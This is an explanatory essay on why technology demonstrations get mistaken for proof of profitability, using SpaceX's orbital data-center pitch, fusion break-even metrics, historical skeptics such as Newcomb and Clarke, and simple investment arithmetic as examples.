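# Technology announcements and investment: how proof that a thing works is taken as proof that it will pay

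## What a demonstration proves and what it leaves open

A demonstration shows publicly that a technology can perform a stated task at least once, regardless of cost. Companies use demonstrations to raise money, and investors often commit that money before anyone knows whether the technology can earn back what it costs to build and run. In June 2026 the rocket and satellite company SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, raising a record $75 billion at a price that, according to Reuters (2026), valued the company at $1.77 trillion. Part of the pitch was a plan for data centers in orbit, with up to a million solar-powered satellites running artificial intelligence. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet* reports that Elon Musk, the chief executive, unveiled the first detailed design of a prototype only days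 before the sale. SpaceX had warned in its filing that the work "may not achieve commercial viability" (Reuters, *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). The warning was accurate, since nobody knew whether the data centers would be commercially viable. But it is weak evidence that the plan will fail, because US securities law requires such warnings and they help shield a company from later lawsuits.

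A technology is technically feasible if people can make it do a task reliably, and economically feasible if customers will pay enough to cover all the costs, including a return on the capital invested. A demonstration is good evidence that the task is possible and some evidence of technical feasibility. It usually gives little information about cost, because the team can choose the conditions, discard failed attempts and spend as much as it needs to.

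### From possibility to a paying business

Between an idea and a business that has paid for itself lie five steps:

1. The task is physically possible: no law of nature forbids it. Theory and calculation can often settle this without a machine.
2. Someone demonstrates it once.
3. The task becomes repeatable. The machine works reliably and on schedule, which is the point at which it is technically feasible.
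4. Customers buy the product at a price above its running cost.
5. Sales over the life of the project also repay the money spent on development and construction, with a return. Only now has the project proved economically feasible.

A technology can stall anywhere on this list. If it stalls between the last two steps, it can look successful, because a project can make money on every sale and still lose money overall.

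Suppose a company spends $200 million to develop and build a fleet of cargo airships that will last ten years. It charges $10,000 a flight, and each flight costs $6,000 in fuel, crew and maintenance. The unit economics, meaning revenue minus cost for one unit of output, are positive at $4,000 a flight. But customers want only 3,000 flights a year. Over ten years, the company earns $120 million above its running costs (30,000 flights × $4,000). That is $80 million short of capital recovery, which means earning back the money spent on development and construction. The company's break-even point, where total revenue equals total cost, is 50,000 flights, or 5,000 a year.

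Even 5,000 flights a year would leave the investors with nothing for ten years of waiting. If they want 8% a year, the fleet has to pay them a fixed annual sum that the standard loan formula gives:

annual payment = capital × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the rate of return and n is the number of years. With $200 million, 8% and ten years, the annual payment is about $29.8 million. Covering it takes about 7,450 flights a year, roughly two and a half times as many as customers want.

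The company should still keep flying. The $200 million is gone whether or not the airships fly, and each flight brings in $4,000 more than it costs. So a company can run a steady service for years and profit on each sale, and its backers can still regret the investment.

### Fusion energy and its three kinds of break-even

Nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, is a useful example because people in the field have separate names for achievements that other industries tend to lump together as "it works". A project reaches scientific break-even when the fuel releases as much energy as was delivered to it, engineering break-even when the plant generates as much electricity as it uses, and economic break-even when the plant's revenue covers its costs.

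Wurzel (2026), in *Fusion Physics · Part 1*, defines scientific gain, written Q, as the fusion power released divided by the heating power that enters the vessel holding the fuel. Scientific break-even is Q = 1. As of August 2026, only one machine had passed it, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which fires lasers at a small fuel target. On April 7, 2025, NIF got 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, its record gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. Among machines that hold the fuel with magnets, the best-known result is a Q of 0.67, which the Joint European Torus in Britain reached in 1997, according to Physics World's *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability*.

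The record shot also shows how far one success is from reliability. It retested a target design that had earlier produced about 5 megajoules and a gain of 2.4, and the laboratory attributes the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse. On that account, small differences in workmanship raised the result by more than half. The facility has since repeated ignition several times, but one of its leaders, Vincent Tang, told users in early 2026 that such shots are "never going to be easy" (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). At the same meeting, the facility's director reported that growing damage to the optics had forced a temporary limit on laser energy, according to the slides (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). These problems don't make the facility a failure as a research instrument, but a power station would need to be far more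 reliable.

Engineering break-even means that a plant makes as much electricity as it uses. The arithmetic is short. For every unit of heating power that enters the vessel, Q + 1 units come out, because the heating power leaves again along with the fusion power. If the plant turns a fraction a of that output into electricity, and its heating system turns a fraction b of electricity into heating power, then a surplus requires

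Q > 1 / (a × b) − 1

A steam turbine converts roughly a third of heat into electricity. With a perfect heating system, a fusion plant therefore needs a Q above 2 to generate more electricity than the heating uses. With radio-wave heating at 60% efficiency it needs about 4, and with a laser at 10% efficiency about 29. NIF's laser is much less efficient. According to the investor newsletter Konvoy, it drew 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver 2.05 megajoules to the target, an efficiency of about 0.7%. At that efficiency a plant would need a Q of more than 400, against the 4.13 achieved. The comparison shows how much the news of "net energy" left out, but it is unfair to laser fusion as an approach, because newer lasers would greatly reduce the Q required.

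Economic break-even is a newer idea. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, define an economic gain, Q_econ, as the income from a plant's energy divided by its costs, averaged over the plant's life. The costs fall into three groups: fuel targets, which each shot destroys; replacements for inner surfaces that wear out; and the fixed costs of staffing the plant and repaying its construction financing with interest. A plant needs a Q_econ of at least 1 to be economically viable, but they call this condition "necessary, but insufficient" because the model omits some real costs.

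The inner surface of a fusion plant shows the difference between covering running costs and recovering capital. Fusion sends fast particles through this surface and gradually ruins it. Under the paper's standard assumptions, which include a power price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the energy that passes through a square meter before it fails is worth about $1.1 million. If replacing that square meter costs more than this, the plant loses money on every cycle, however cheap the rest of it is. To repay construction as well, the replacement has to cost roughly $0.3 million or less. A plant whose surface costs $0.6 million a square meter would therefore, like the airship company, earn more than its consumables cost but probably never recover its capital.

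Whyte and colleagues' limit of $0.3 million comes to about $38,000 a tonne if the replaced part is solid steel a meter thick. Cars sell for about $25,000 a tonne, but a large jet engine, perhaps a closer match for a precise component that must survive extreme conditions, costs about $3.8 million a tonne, a hundred times the limit. Designers can avoid this problem by using less solid material, for instance by surrounding the fuel with liquid that does not wear out. The model also suggests a limit of about three months for each replacement, while the equivalent job at ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, would take two years.

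Under the same model, if a plant could turn 40% of the record shot's 8.6 megajoules into electricity, which NIF has no equipment to do, the electricity would sell for a little under ten cents. The fuel target would have to cost less than that for the plant to make a profit.

These figures do not count against fusion itself. In one illustrative run, Whyte and colleagues got an average Q_econ of about 1.57, well above 1. In another, where they let two design properties vary together, a significant share of the outcomes fell below 1. The inputs to both runs are assumptions, because nobody has yet built and operated a fusion power plant or replaced one of these surfaces in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) also finds that scientific and technological hurdles remain. Fusion has passed the second of the five steps above and, in one laboratory,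 has begun the third.

### Why money has to come before proof

In most capital-intensive industries, investors have to pay before they can observe the last two steps, running costs and capital recovery. Running costs depend on how long parts last, how often the machine stops and how many people it takes to look after it. Investors can measure these properly only by running a full-sized plant, which somebody has to pay for first. Whyte and colleagues point out that every fusion design requires complex equipment to be manufactured and assembled before it generates any power. Capital recovery takes even longer to observe, because the evidence is complete only when the plant is old.

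The carmaker Tesla began selling its first car in 2008 but, according to Quartz, did not post a full year of net income until 2020. In between, it needed outside money, including a $465 million loan from the US Department of Energy in 2010, when very little private capital was available. Battery prices meanwhile fell far enough to make its cars affordable to a mass market. An investor who insisted on seeing a profit first would have stayed out for more than a decade, and if every investor had done so, Tesla would probably not have become profitable.

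Early funding can also be sensible when failure is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a physically possible venture has four steps left and an even chance of passing each one once it has passed those before. Its chance of becoming a business that repays its capital is one in sixteen. A successful demonstration of the first step raises this to one in eight. The venture is now worth twice as much, so investors can reasonably pay more for it, although it will still fail seven times out of eight. At those odds, a payoff of twenty times the stake would justify the risk, but five times would not. It would be a mistake to treat the demonstration as proof that the venture will pass the remaining three steps.

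It is therefore useful to ask what evidence supports early funding and whether the amount is in proportion to it. Some public programs build that proportion into their rules. The US agency ARPA-E, which funds high-risk energy research, set a funding ceiling for each stage of evidence in one of its fusion programs. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (2025) lists $1 million for a theoretical analysis showing that net energy gain is possible, and $5 million for simulations indicating that commercially relevant gains are plausible. A later Department of Energy program asked companies to propose milestones with a federal sum attached to each, and expected private funding alongside. According to the *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), the program was intended to continue beyond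 five years while credible companies made meaningful progress and kept raising private funding. The private funding condition is a weaker test if investors in turn take federal support as a good sign, because each side is then partly relying on the other's judgment.

Private investors follow looser rules. Private fusion companies raised almost $4.5 billion in a year, 70% more than in the year before, according to Physics World. Some investment in fusion has followed real tests. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, is building a magnetic fusion machine named SPARC, and early reviewers' main doubt was whether it could make the magnets. A large prototype magnet worked in 2021. According to the company's own account, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), that test "unlocked" a $1.8 billion funding round. The test answered that doubt but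 gave no information about what the electricity would cost. The company raised a further $1 billion in July 2026, when SPARC was still months from starting up (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

The link between money and evidence is harder to see from outside at Helion, another fusion company, whose funding grew as its delivery date became less certain. On September 8, 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company, then valued at $15.5 billion, was hedging on when it would sell electricity. A week later, its funding round had grown to $500 million despite uncertainty over its timeline for supplying Microsoft, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026). Helion's backers may have seen test results that the public has not.

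SpaceX's investors had better evidence for part of what they bought. The company's Falcon 9 rocket flies routinely, one of its boosters had completed 35 missions, and its Starlink satellite network has millions of paying customers. But investors had no working data center in orbit whose costs anyone could measure. Scientific American found that the company's earlier record made this newer part of the pitch persuasive. Caleb Henry, an analyst at the research firm Quilty Space, told the magazine that Musk has a way of doing what the industry thought impossible, but he was arguing from the company's past without any measured cost of computing in space.

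## What follows when skeptics have been proved wrong

Henry's remark is a mild version of the refuted-skeptic argument: the inference that because skeptics were wrong about whether a thing could be done, those who doubt that it will pay are probably wrong too. People who use the argument rarely spell it out. In its strongest form it rests on a long record, so that nobody can put it down to one lucky success:

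1. Experts said that a team could not do certain things.
2. The team did them, again and again.
3. Luck is a poor explanation for such a record, so the team must be unusually skilled.
4. The experts have also shown that they misjudge this team.
5. Experts now doubt that the team's next project will make money.
6. So the project will probably make money.

When skeptics who said a machine would not work have been proved wrong, an investor would be unwise to ignore that record. But the people who doubt that the machine will make a profit may not be the same people, and profit is a different subject. Even if they are the same people, a critic's poor judgment is only a reason to disregard his doubts and go back to what other evidence suggests about such projects. It would be a reason to expect a profit only if he were wrong so consistently that his doubts were a good sign.

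### The argument in use

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which owns SpaceX shares, published a long case for the company in June 2026. *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun* describes a board that had spent two decades watching Musk make predictions that "sounded impossible before they came true". Its examples are carrying people to orbit, landing and reusing rockets, and building a large satellite internet business. a16z concedes that the predictions were often too optimistic about timing, but calls them "almost never wrong on direction".

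The essay recalls that when a16z was studying SpaceX in 2019, several people told the firm that the economics of Starlink would never work. The first customer dishes cost about $3,000 to make and sold for $499, but SpaceX then brought the manufacturing cost down. Because these skeptics had doubted the cost, their error is much better evidence of SpaceX's commercial ability than a rocket landing would be. On data centers in orbit, however, the essay relies on engineering talent. It quotes Gavin Baker, an early SpaceX investor, who calls the company's engineers the most talented on Earth and reports that "they're very confident they have solved this". Like Henry's remark, this contains no measured cost. To its credit, the essay also calls Musk's bet on orbital power an open question.

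Musk made a related argument in August 2026, when he defended SpaceX's spending on ground-based data centers on its first earnings call as a public company. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he called them a "trivial problem" next to rockets and compared SpaceX's entry into the business to the New York Yankees playing a children's baseball team. The idea is that people who can do the harder thing can do the easier one. That is plausible for construction. xAI, the AI company SpaceX has since absorbed, had 100,000 chips running in a converted Memphis factory within 122 days.

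SpaceX's success at landing rockets despite skeptics is stronger evidence that its technology will work than that its AI business will be profitable. Rivals such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have sold computing for years and know a great deal about doing it cheaply. In the quarter Musk was discussing, SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure and took in $2.6 billion of AI revenue. One quarter can't show whether that spending will pay off, since the equipment should earn money for several years.

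Later that month, Musk derided critics who call the orbital plan impossible because of cooling but don't know how much heat a square meter of radiator can shed (Benzinga, *SPCX CEO Elon Musk Mocks AI-in-Space Critics*, 2026). That seems a fair reply to them, but it doesn't address doubts about whether the plan makes economic sense. The same article reports that experts had questioned whether SpaceX could manage heat, radiation, launch costs and aging hardware economically. Fortune (2026) also found experts who accepted that limited computing in orbit was feasible but doubted its cost and scale.

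### What the famous skeptics had said

The a16z essay opened a series named *Profiles of the Future*, which is also the title of a 1962 book by Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer and advocate of space travel. The book is probably the best-known collection of experts' mistakes about technology. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints most of the relevant chapter. Clarke calls the most common mistake a "failure of nerve", in which an expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. Most of his examples are fair, but they mix people who thought a thing could not be done with people who thought it would cost too much.

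Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, argued in an essay that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. He thought the proof was as complete as any proof of a physical fact could be. The essay appeared on October 22, 1903, according to Today in Science History, and Newcomb (1906) reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A machine small enough for a watch case might therefore fly around a room, while one big enough to carry a man probably would not leave the ground. He also asked how a pilot could ever land when only speed was holding him up. Eight weeks after the essay appeared, the Wright brothers refuted him by flying a machine made of wood and cloth and powered by a gasoline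 engine.

Newcomb was more hopeful about the airship, which floats, because the size rule works in its favor. But he thought that even an airship that could cross the Atlantic might not be able to compete with steamships. Carrying goods across the ocean was already cheap, and much of the expense lay in loading, unloading and local delivery. He guessed that sending a pair of shoes from a New York shop to the customer's home cost much more than shipping them across the Atlantic. Although he had been badly wrong about whether people could fly, his doubts about the airship as a business were correct. Airships carried paying passengers across the Atlantic in the 1920s and 1930s but never took much business from ships.

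Newcomb's later conduct gives the refuted-skeptic argument some support, though. By Clarke's account, when Newcomb heard that the Wrights had succeeded, he conceded that flying machines might be possible but insisted that they had no practical importance, because they could never lift a passenger as well as a pilot. A critic who switches from "impossible" to "useless" as soon as the machine works has probably not studied its uses carefully, so his new doubt deserves less weight than that of someone who had been examining the costs all along.

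Another astronomer, William H. Pickering, wrote a few years after the first flights that an aeroplane might cross the Atlantic with one or two people aboard, but that only a man rich enough to own a yacht could afford it. He was eventually proved wrong, so doubts about cost can be mistaken too. But scheduled passenger flights across the Atlantic did not begin until 1939, in aircraft that had little in common with the ones he knew, and anyone who invested in Atlantic air travel when his article came out would have waited about three decades for them.

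The *New York Times* made a simpler mistake in January 1920, when an editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for supposing that a rocket could work in a vacuum. The writer believed it would have nothing to push against. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. The error was about high-school physics and has no bearing on what a rocket flight costs or who would buy one.

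In 1936 Richard Woolley, later Britain's Astronomer Royal, reviewed a book on rockets for the journal *Nature* and dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable". The book's author had pointed out that people once thought aeroplanes impossible too, and Woolley replied that such an analogy "may be misleading". His logic was sound, since the success of aeroplanes is weak evidence about rockets, but he was wrong about rockets. Twenty years later he told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". Clarke quotes only the insult, but the longer version in *Time* magazine includes a reason. Woolley did not think anybody would put up enough money, and he thought telescopes would be a better use of it. The US government then spent roughly $25 billion on the Apollo program without expecting to earn it back. Woolley had misjudged what a government would pay for, but Apollo did not test whether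 space travel to the Moon would be profitable.

*Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Clarke admits that he and other propagandists for space flight "overestimated the time scale and underestimated the cost". He says they would have been completely discouraged if they had known in the 1930s that the cost would run to billions. He also told readers that the book dealt only with what people could eventually do, and that he didn't mind whether this took ten years or ten thousand. Investors do have to care how long it takes. Clarke described the communications satellite in 1945 but didn't try to patent it, because he didn't expect to see one working while he was still in his forties.

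A more recent group of skeptics also made weaker claims than people now attribute to them. In March 2014 SpaceX was preparing to test whether a used rocket stage could come down softly on the sea. The Space Review's *Reusability and other issues facing the launch industry* (2014) reports what rival executives said about reusable rockets at a conference that month. Phil Slack, who ran the company that sold Russian Proton launches, said of reusability, "I don't think anybody would say no", but he expected no company except SpaceX to look at it for ten years. The head of Arianespace was studying it but did not consider it a priority. Several of the executives expected the world to go on launching 20 to 25 large commercial satellites a year, and in a market that small a cheaper rocket can win few extra flights. Only the SpaceX executive on the panel thought that lower prices would bring in more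 customers. The rival executives made poor commercial judgments, since Falcon 9's skeptics turned out to be wrong about cost as well as engineering, but they did not call reusability impossible.

### What a demonstration does to the odds

Some arithmetic shows how much a defeated skeptic is worth. The chance that a technology pays is the product of two others:

chance that it pays = chance that it works × chance that it pays if it works

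Suppose a company's new technology has a 0.2 chance of working and, if it works, a 0.3 chance of being profitable. Before a demonstration, the chance that it will be profitable is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If a demonstration settles that the technology works, the chance of its working becomes 1 and the chance that it will be profitable rises to 0.3.

The demonstration raises the chance of commercial success fivefold, from 0.06 to 0.3, and investors are right to respond. If success would be worth $1 billion and failure nothing, the whole project was worth $60 million before the demonstration and is worth $300 million after it. But proof that the technology works cannot raise the chance above 0.3. Anyone who now pays $600 million for the project is acting as if the chance were 0.6, and needs evidence about cost or demand to justify the difference.

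The rise is larger when the feat seemed less likely beforehand, but it always ends at the same place:

| Chance that it works, before | Chance that it pays, before | Chance that it pays, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 5 times |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.3 | 50 times |

This may explain some of the argument's appeal. When almost every expert has called a thing impossible, showing that it works greatly improves the prospects of whoever owns it. People can easily mistake a large improvement for a strong position. The project in the bottom row has had by far the most dramatic success, but it is still more likely than not to lose money.

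Real demonstrations usually prove less than the example assumes. If one success raises the chance that the technology works reliably from 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance that it pays if it works reliably stays at 0.3, the overall chance that it pays rises to only 0.18. Some demonstrations also reveal something about running costs, and then the 0.3 should change as well. But it changes because of the cost information, and a company that has such information can publish it.

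A team's brilliant technical record can raise the 0.3, by an amount that depends on how much more common such records are among teams whose working technologies pay than among teams whose working technologies don't. A chance of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7. If such records are equally common in both groups, the odds stay the same. If they are twice as common among the teams whose technologies pay, the odds become 6 to 7, a chance of about 0.46. If they are four times as common, the odds become 12 to 7, a chance of about 0.63.

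Believers and doubters disagree mostly about that ratio, which nobody seems to have measured. It is probably above one, since skilled engineers are often good at making things cheaper. But it is unlikely to be very high for purely technical feats, because excellent engineers also built machines that never repaid their cost, such as Concorde. A record of proving skeptics wrong about cost, like the one SpaceX has for Starlink's dishes, should count for more.

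### Why the vindicated skeptics are hard to find

Clarke's chapter lists many experts who were wrong and none who were right. He was open about this, writing that it is more instructive to see where prophets have failed than where they have succeeded. The choice made sense for a warning against timidity, but it makes the list almost useless as evidence of how often experts are wrong.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Broca's Brain* (1979) that people laughed at Columbus, at Fulton and at the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." Lists of famous people who were wrongly dismissed leave out those who were rightly dismissed. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 inventions and are right about 980 of them. The twenty they got wrong become part of ordinary life, and those dismissals become famous because they now sound absurd. The other 980 inventions are mostly forgotten, and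 so are the correct predictions that they would fail. A reader who knows only the twenty famous cases cannot tell whether the experts were right 98% of the time or 2% of the time.

Skeptics about cost are even easier to forget. If they persuade investors, nobody builds the project, so there are no losses to prove them right. If the project goes ahead and loses money, it may keep running anyway, as the airship company did.

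Enthusiasts also make mistakes, but people who collect the errors of skeptics tend to leave these out. Edge's *Predicting the Future* recalls experts who confidently promised the paperless office, space colonies and a flying car in every garage. A forecaster who makes one surprising, correct prediction can escape this sort of scrutiny. The Space Review observes that when an unlikely prediction comes true, people hail the forecaster as a seer and ask for more predictions. Its example is Clarke, who was right about satellites and also predicted that within a few generations all serious astronomy would take place on the Moon or in space.

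Selection affects companies as well as critics. SpaceX's first three rockets failed, and by a16z's account the company had money for one more launch in 2008. If that one had failed, nobody would now cite its record, and the people who called it a bad investment would have been right, but they would have been forgotten. Other teams of similar ability presumably did fail at that point. SpaceX has since landed rockets hundreds of times, which isn't a matter of luck, but the famous survivors are still a poor guide to how a bold and skilled company usually fares.

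### How far SpaceX's record carries over to money

Counting every commitment, including the missed ones, corrects for selective memory. PitchBook, a research firm that covers private companies, did this for SpaceX just after the share sale. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026) lists 51 commitments from the company's history, of which 41 had reached a definite outcome. SpaceX met 66% of those 41, and 17% on time. The average delay was almost 20 months, or 2.2 years excluding the commitments it met on schedule.

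| Kind of commitment | Total | Achieved | Missed or canceled | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicles | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Crewed flight | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Starlink | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of launches | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Starship development | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Mars | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Financial targets and launch cost | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All others | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

PitchBook decided which statements were commitments and what counted as delivery, so another analyst firm could reach different totals. The 66% includes three commitments that SpaceX met only in part or in modified form; without them the figure is 59%. The categories also add up to 26 achievements, while the percentage implies 27. These issues don't change the general picture that SpaceX eventually delivered every launch vehicle and every crewed flight that has come due, although the Falcon Heavy rocket was five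 years late and the first flight with astronauts was three years late.

PitchBook's count has no results on money yet, because the two commitments it classes as financial and the one it classes as launch cost are all pending. Its commentary, however, names two older targets that SpaceX missed. Internal plans from 2015 projected that Starlink would earn $12 billion by 2022 and $30 billion by 2025, but it earned $11.4 billion in 2025. In 2019 the company expected to spend $2 billion to $3 billion developing Starship, its new and much larger rocket, but it has so far spent about $15 billion, at least five times as much. PitchBook concludes that the company's record is weakest in financial projections. Two examples are weak evidence for that, and Starlink brings in far more than it costs to run even though it missed its target. But an overrun as large as Starship's makes it much harder to recover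 the capital invested.

SpaceX's record does seem to be a good guide to work that resembles what it has already done. Its early launch forecasts were far too high, but in 2025, with Falcon 9 flights long routine, it aimed for at least 175 launches and managed 165. PitchBook found that the company's promises become less reliable as they move from repeated operations like this to things it is still inventing. A new business that depends on a new rocket is much closer to the second kind of work.

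Making money also depends on people whom the engineers don't control. Unlike physical obstacles, competitors respond when a product works. They copy it, cut their prices or improve what they already sell. Newcomb was wrong about flight, but his essay on it gave sound advice. He wrote that people who argue from earlier successes should keep in mind "the conditions on which success has depended."

Quartz identifies several such conditions for Musk's companies. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract in December 2008, when the company was weeks from collapse. The price of battery packs, on which Tesla depended, fell by 90% between 2010 and 2025. Meanwhile, the gasoline cars and disposable rockets they set out to replace were not getting much cheaper or better, which gave both companies time to catch up. Data centers on the ground have become cheaper and much faster to build over the past decade,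 so orbital data centers may have less time to catch up.

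## How an announcement becomes investment

The refuted-skeptic argument explains only part of the investment that follows an announcement, because investors also respond to feats that nobody had called impossible. They can invest without believing that the technology will probably be profitable, either because their rivals may already be investing in it or because the possible return may be large enough to justify the risk.

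### Promises that turn into requirements

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described one route from announcement to investment in his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*. Someone claims that a technology will soon be able to do something. If enough people accept the claim, funders put it on their agendas and companies write it into their plans, with targets that engineers have to meet. The promise then becomes a requirement, even for companies that never made it, because a firm that ignores the target may have nothing to sell when its rivals reach it.

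Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was publishing roadmaps of what chips would need to look like in each future year and which problems suppliers had to solve by then. A maker of chip-printing machines that planned for slower progress would have lost its customers. The forecast held for decades partly because so many firms spent money to keep up with it. It also held because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next, though the roadmaps could not guarantee those sales.

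*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Mads Borup and colleagues, argues that expectations attract money and allies, and so help to bring about the future they describe. This works better for technical goals than for profits. If ten companies believe a promise, they will probably solve the engineering problems sooner than one company would. But the ten then compete for the same customers, which lowers the price any of them can charge.

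Confidence can also grow with distance from the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the designers of guidance systems for American nuclear missiles were more aware of the uncertainties than the officials who relied on the results. He called this dip in doubt among committed users the "certainty trough". Investors in a new technology are often in the officials' position, because they have committed themselves to it but didn't see the failed attempts in the laboratory.

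Industry analysts such as Gartner make a living from expectations, selling research and advice about technology. Gartner's clients include both buyers and sellers of technology. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied these firms in *The Business of Expectations* (2010) and called them "promissory organizations". When an analyst firm names a new class of product and ranks the suppliers, suppliers want a place in the ranking and customers start to wonder whether they need a plan for buying one. The forecast is then part of the reason companies spend money on the product. Clients renew their subscriptions because the advice is useful now, for instance in defending a budget, rather than because the forecasts come true.

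Customers can feel the same pressure as suppliers. An airline that feared being the last to fly a supersonic aircraft could take an option on Concorde, and investors and governments could then read the list of options as demand. Such soft orders show that customers don't want to miss out, but because they commit the buyer to little or nothing, they are poor evidence of what those customers will pay.

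Most of the evidence for this route comes from case studies. These show convincingly that engineers, officials and executives refer to shared expectations when they justify spending, but not how much of the money would have been spent anyway, because nobody can observe the same technology without the promises made about it.

### What a long shot is worth

Suppose a stake in a company will be worth $40 billion if its technology succeeds and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of success is 5%. The stake is worth 5% of $40 billion, or $2 billion, so it is a good bet at $1 billion and a bad one at $3 billion. The price decides whether the stake is a good investment, and both an enthusiast who describes the $40 billion and a skeptic who points to the 95% chance of failure leave it out.

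Anyone who pays $3 billion needs a chance of success of at least 7.5%. The trouble is that hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 7.5% chance when a technology has no close precedent. Small changes to the other assumptions matter as much:

| Change to the example | Value of the stake |
|---|---|
| None | $2 billion |
| The chance of success is 3% | $1.2 billion |
| The chance of success is 8% | $3.2 billion |
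| Later fundraising halves the early investors' share | $1 billion |
| The $40 billion arrives after ten years, and investors want 8% a year | $0.93 billion |

The last two rows describe ordinary features of capital-intensive projects. Either one alone would eliminate the margin on the stake that cost $1 billion, and together they would make it a clearly bad investment.

Venture capital firms deal with long odds by making many bets. Twenty separate stakes like the one in the first row, at $1 billion each, cost $20 billion and have an expected payoff of $40 billion, but there is a 36% chance that all twenty fail. At $3 billion each, the stakes cost $60 billion, so a single success would leave the investor $20 billion short. The investor would need at least two successes, which has a probability of about 26%. Both probabilities assume that the bets are independent, but twenty companies that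 all depend on the same technology might well fail together.

Paying in stages can turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose the 5% chance of success combines a 25% chance of passing an early test with a 20% chance of succeeding after that. An investor who pays $3 billion at the outset spends more than the expected payoff of $2 billion. An investor who pays $600 million for the test, and the other $2.4 billion only if the company passes, spends an average of $1.2 billion for the same expected payoff, because three times out of four the investor stops after losing $600 million.

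The best financial argument for funding demonstrations is that a failed test can save the investor from spending more. The test loses that value if the investor would go ahead whatever the result, or if the company can repeat the attempt in private until it works and announce only the success.

### Booms without foolish investors

Share prices around a new technology often rise steeply and then collapse. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer an explanation in which everybody is rational, whereas people usually blame irrational investors. The explanation builds on their earlier work on uncertain growth.

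A standard formula for the price of a share is

price = dividend / (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the annual return that investors require. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the formula to a share with a $1 dividend and a discount rate of 10%. If the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average growth rate is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, which is the average of its value at 1% growth (about $11) and at 9% growth ($100).

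So an announcement can raise a company's value without improving the average forecast, as long as it makes an extreme success more plausible. The same arithmetic makes the value of such shares sensitive to small changes of opinion. If investors lower their estimate of the chance of high growth from 50% to 40%, the value falls by 16%, to $46.67. The example relies heavily on the assumption that the dividend could grow by 9% a year forever, which no company has ever achieved. That case accounts for about nine-tenths of the $55.56.

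The 2009 model adds an account of why prices later fall. It has an "old economy", which produces nearly everything, and a tiny "new economy" that tries out a new technology. Nobody knows how much more productive the technology would make the whole economy. Investors start with an average guess of zero and learn by watching the new firms. At a set date, the old economy decides whether to convert to the technology for good. It does so only if the estimated gain in productivity is at least

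−log(1 − κ) / A + ½ (γ − 1) A σ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A grows with the time left to benefit. Under the model's main assumptions, the hurdle is about four percentage points a year. The cost of conversion accounts for just over half a point, and the rest is compensation for uncertainty. A technology can therefore look better than the existing one on average and still not be worth adopting.

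Good news about the technology has two effects on the new firms' share prices. It pushes prices up by raising expected profits, and it pushes them down by making widespread adoption more likely. While the technology is used on a small scale, investors can protect themselves from its failure by owning other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they demand a higher return for holding the shares, which lowers the price. In the simulations, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later. In a simulation designed to resemble the arrival of the internet, the new firms' market value grows fivefold and then halves.

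Investors in the model could not have profited from knowing about this rise and fall in prices. At the start, a technology has only about a 2% chance of adoption, and the pattern appears when one looks back at the few that succeeded. Across all 50,000 simulations, investors earned on average exactly the return they had expected.

Pástor and Veronesi found some support for the model in real prices. Beta measures how far an index's shares tend to move for each 1% move in other shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose from 1.0 to 2.0, as the model predicts when a technology spreads. American railroad shares showed a similar pattern in the 1850s, although the financial panic of 1857 is an obvious alternative explanation.

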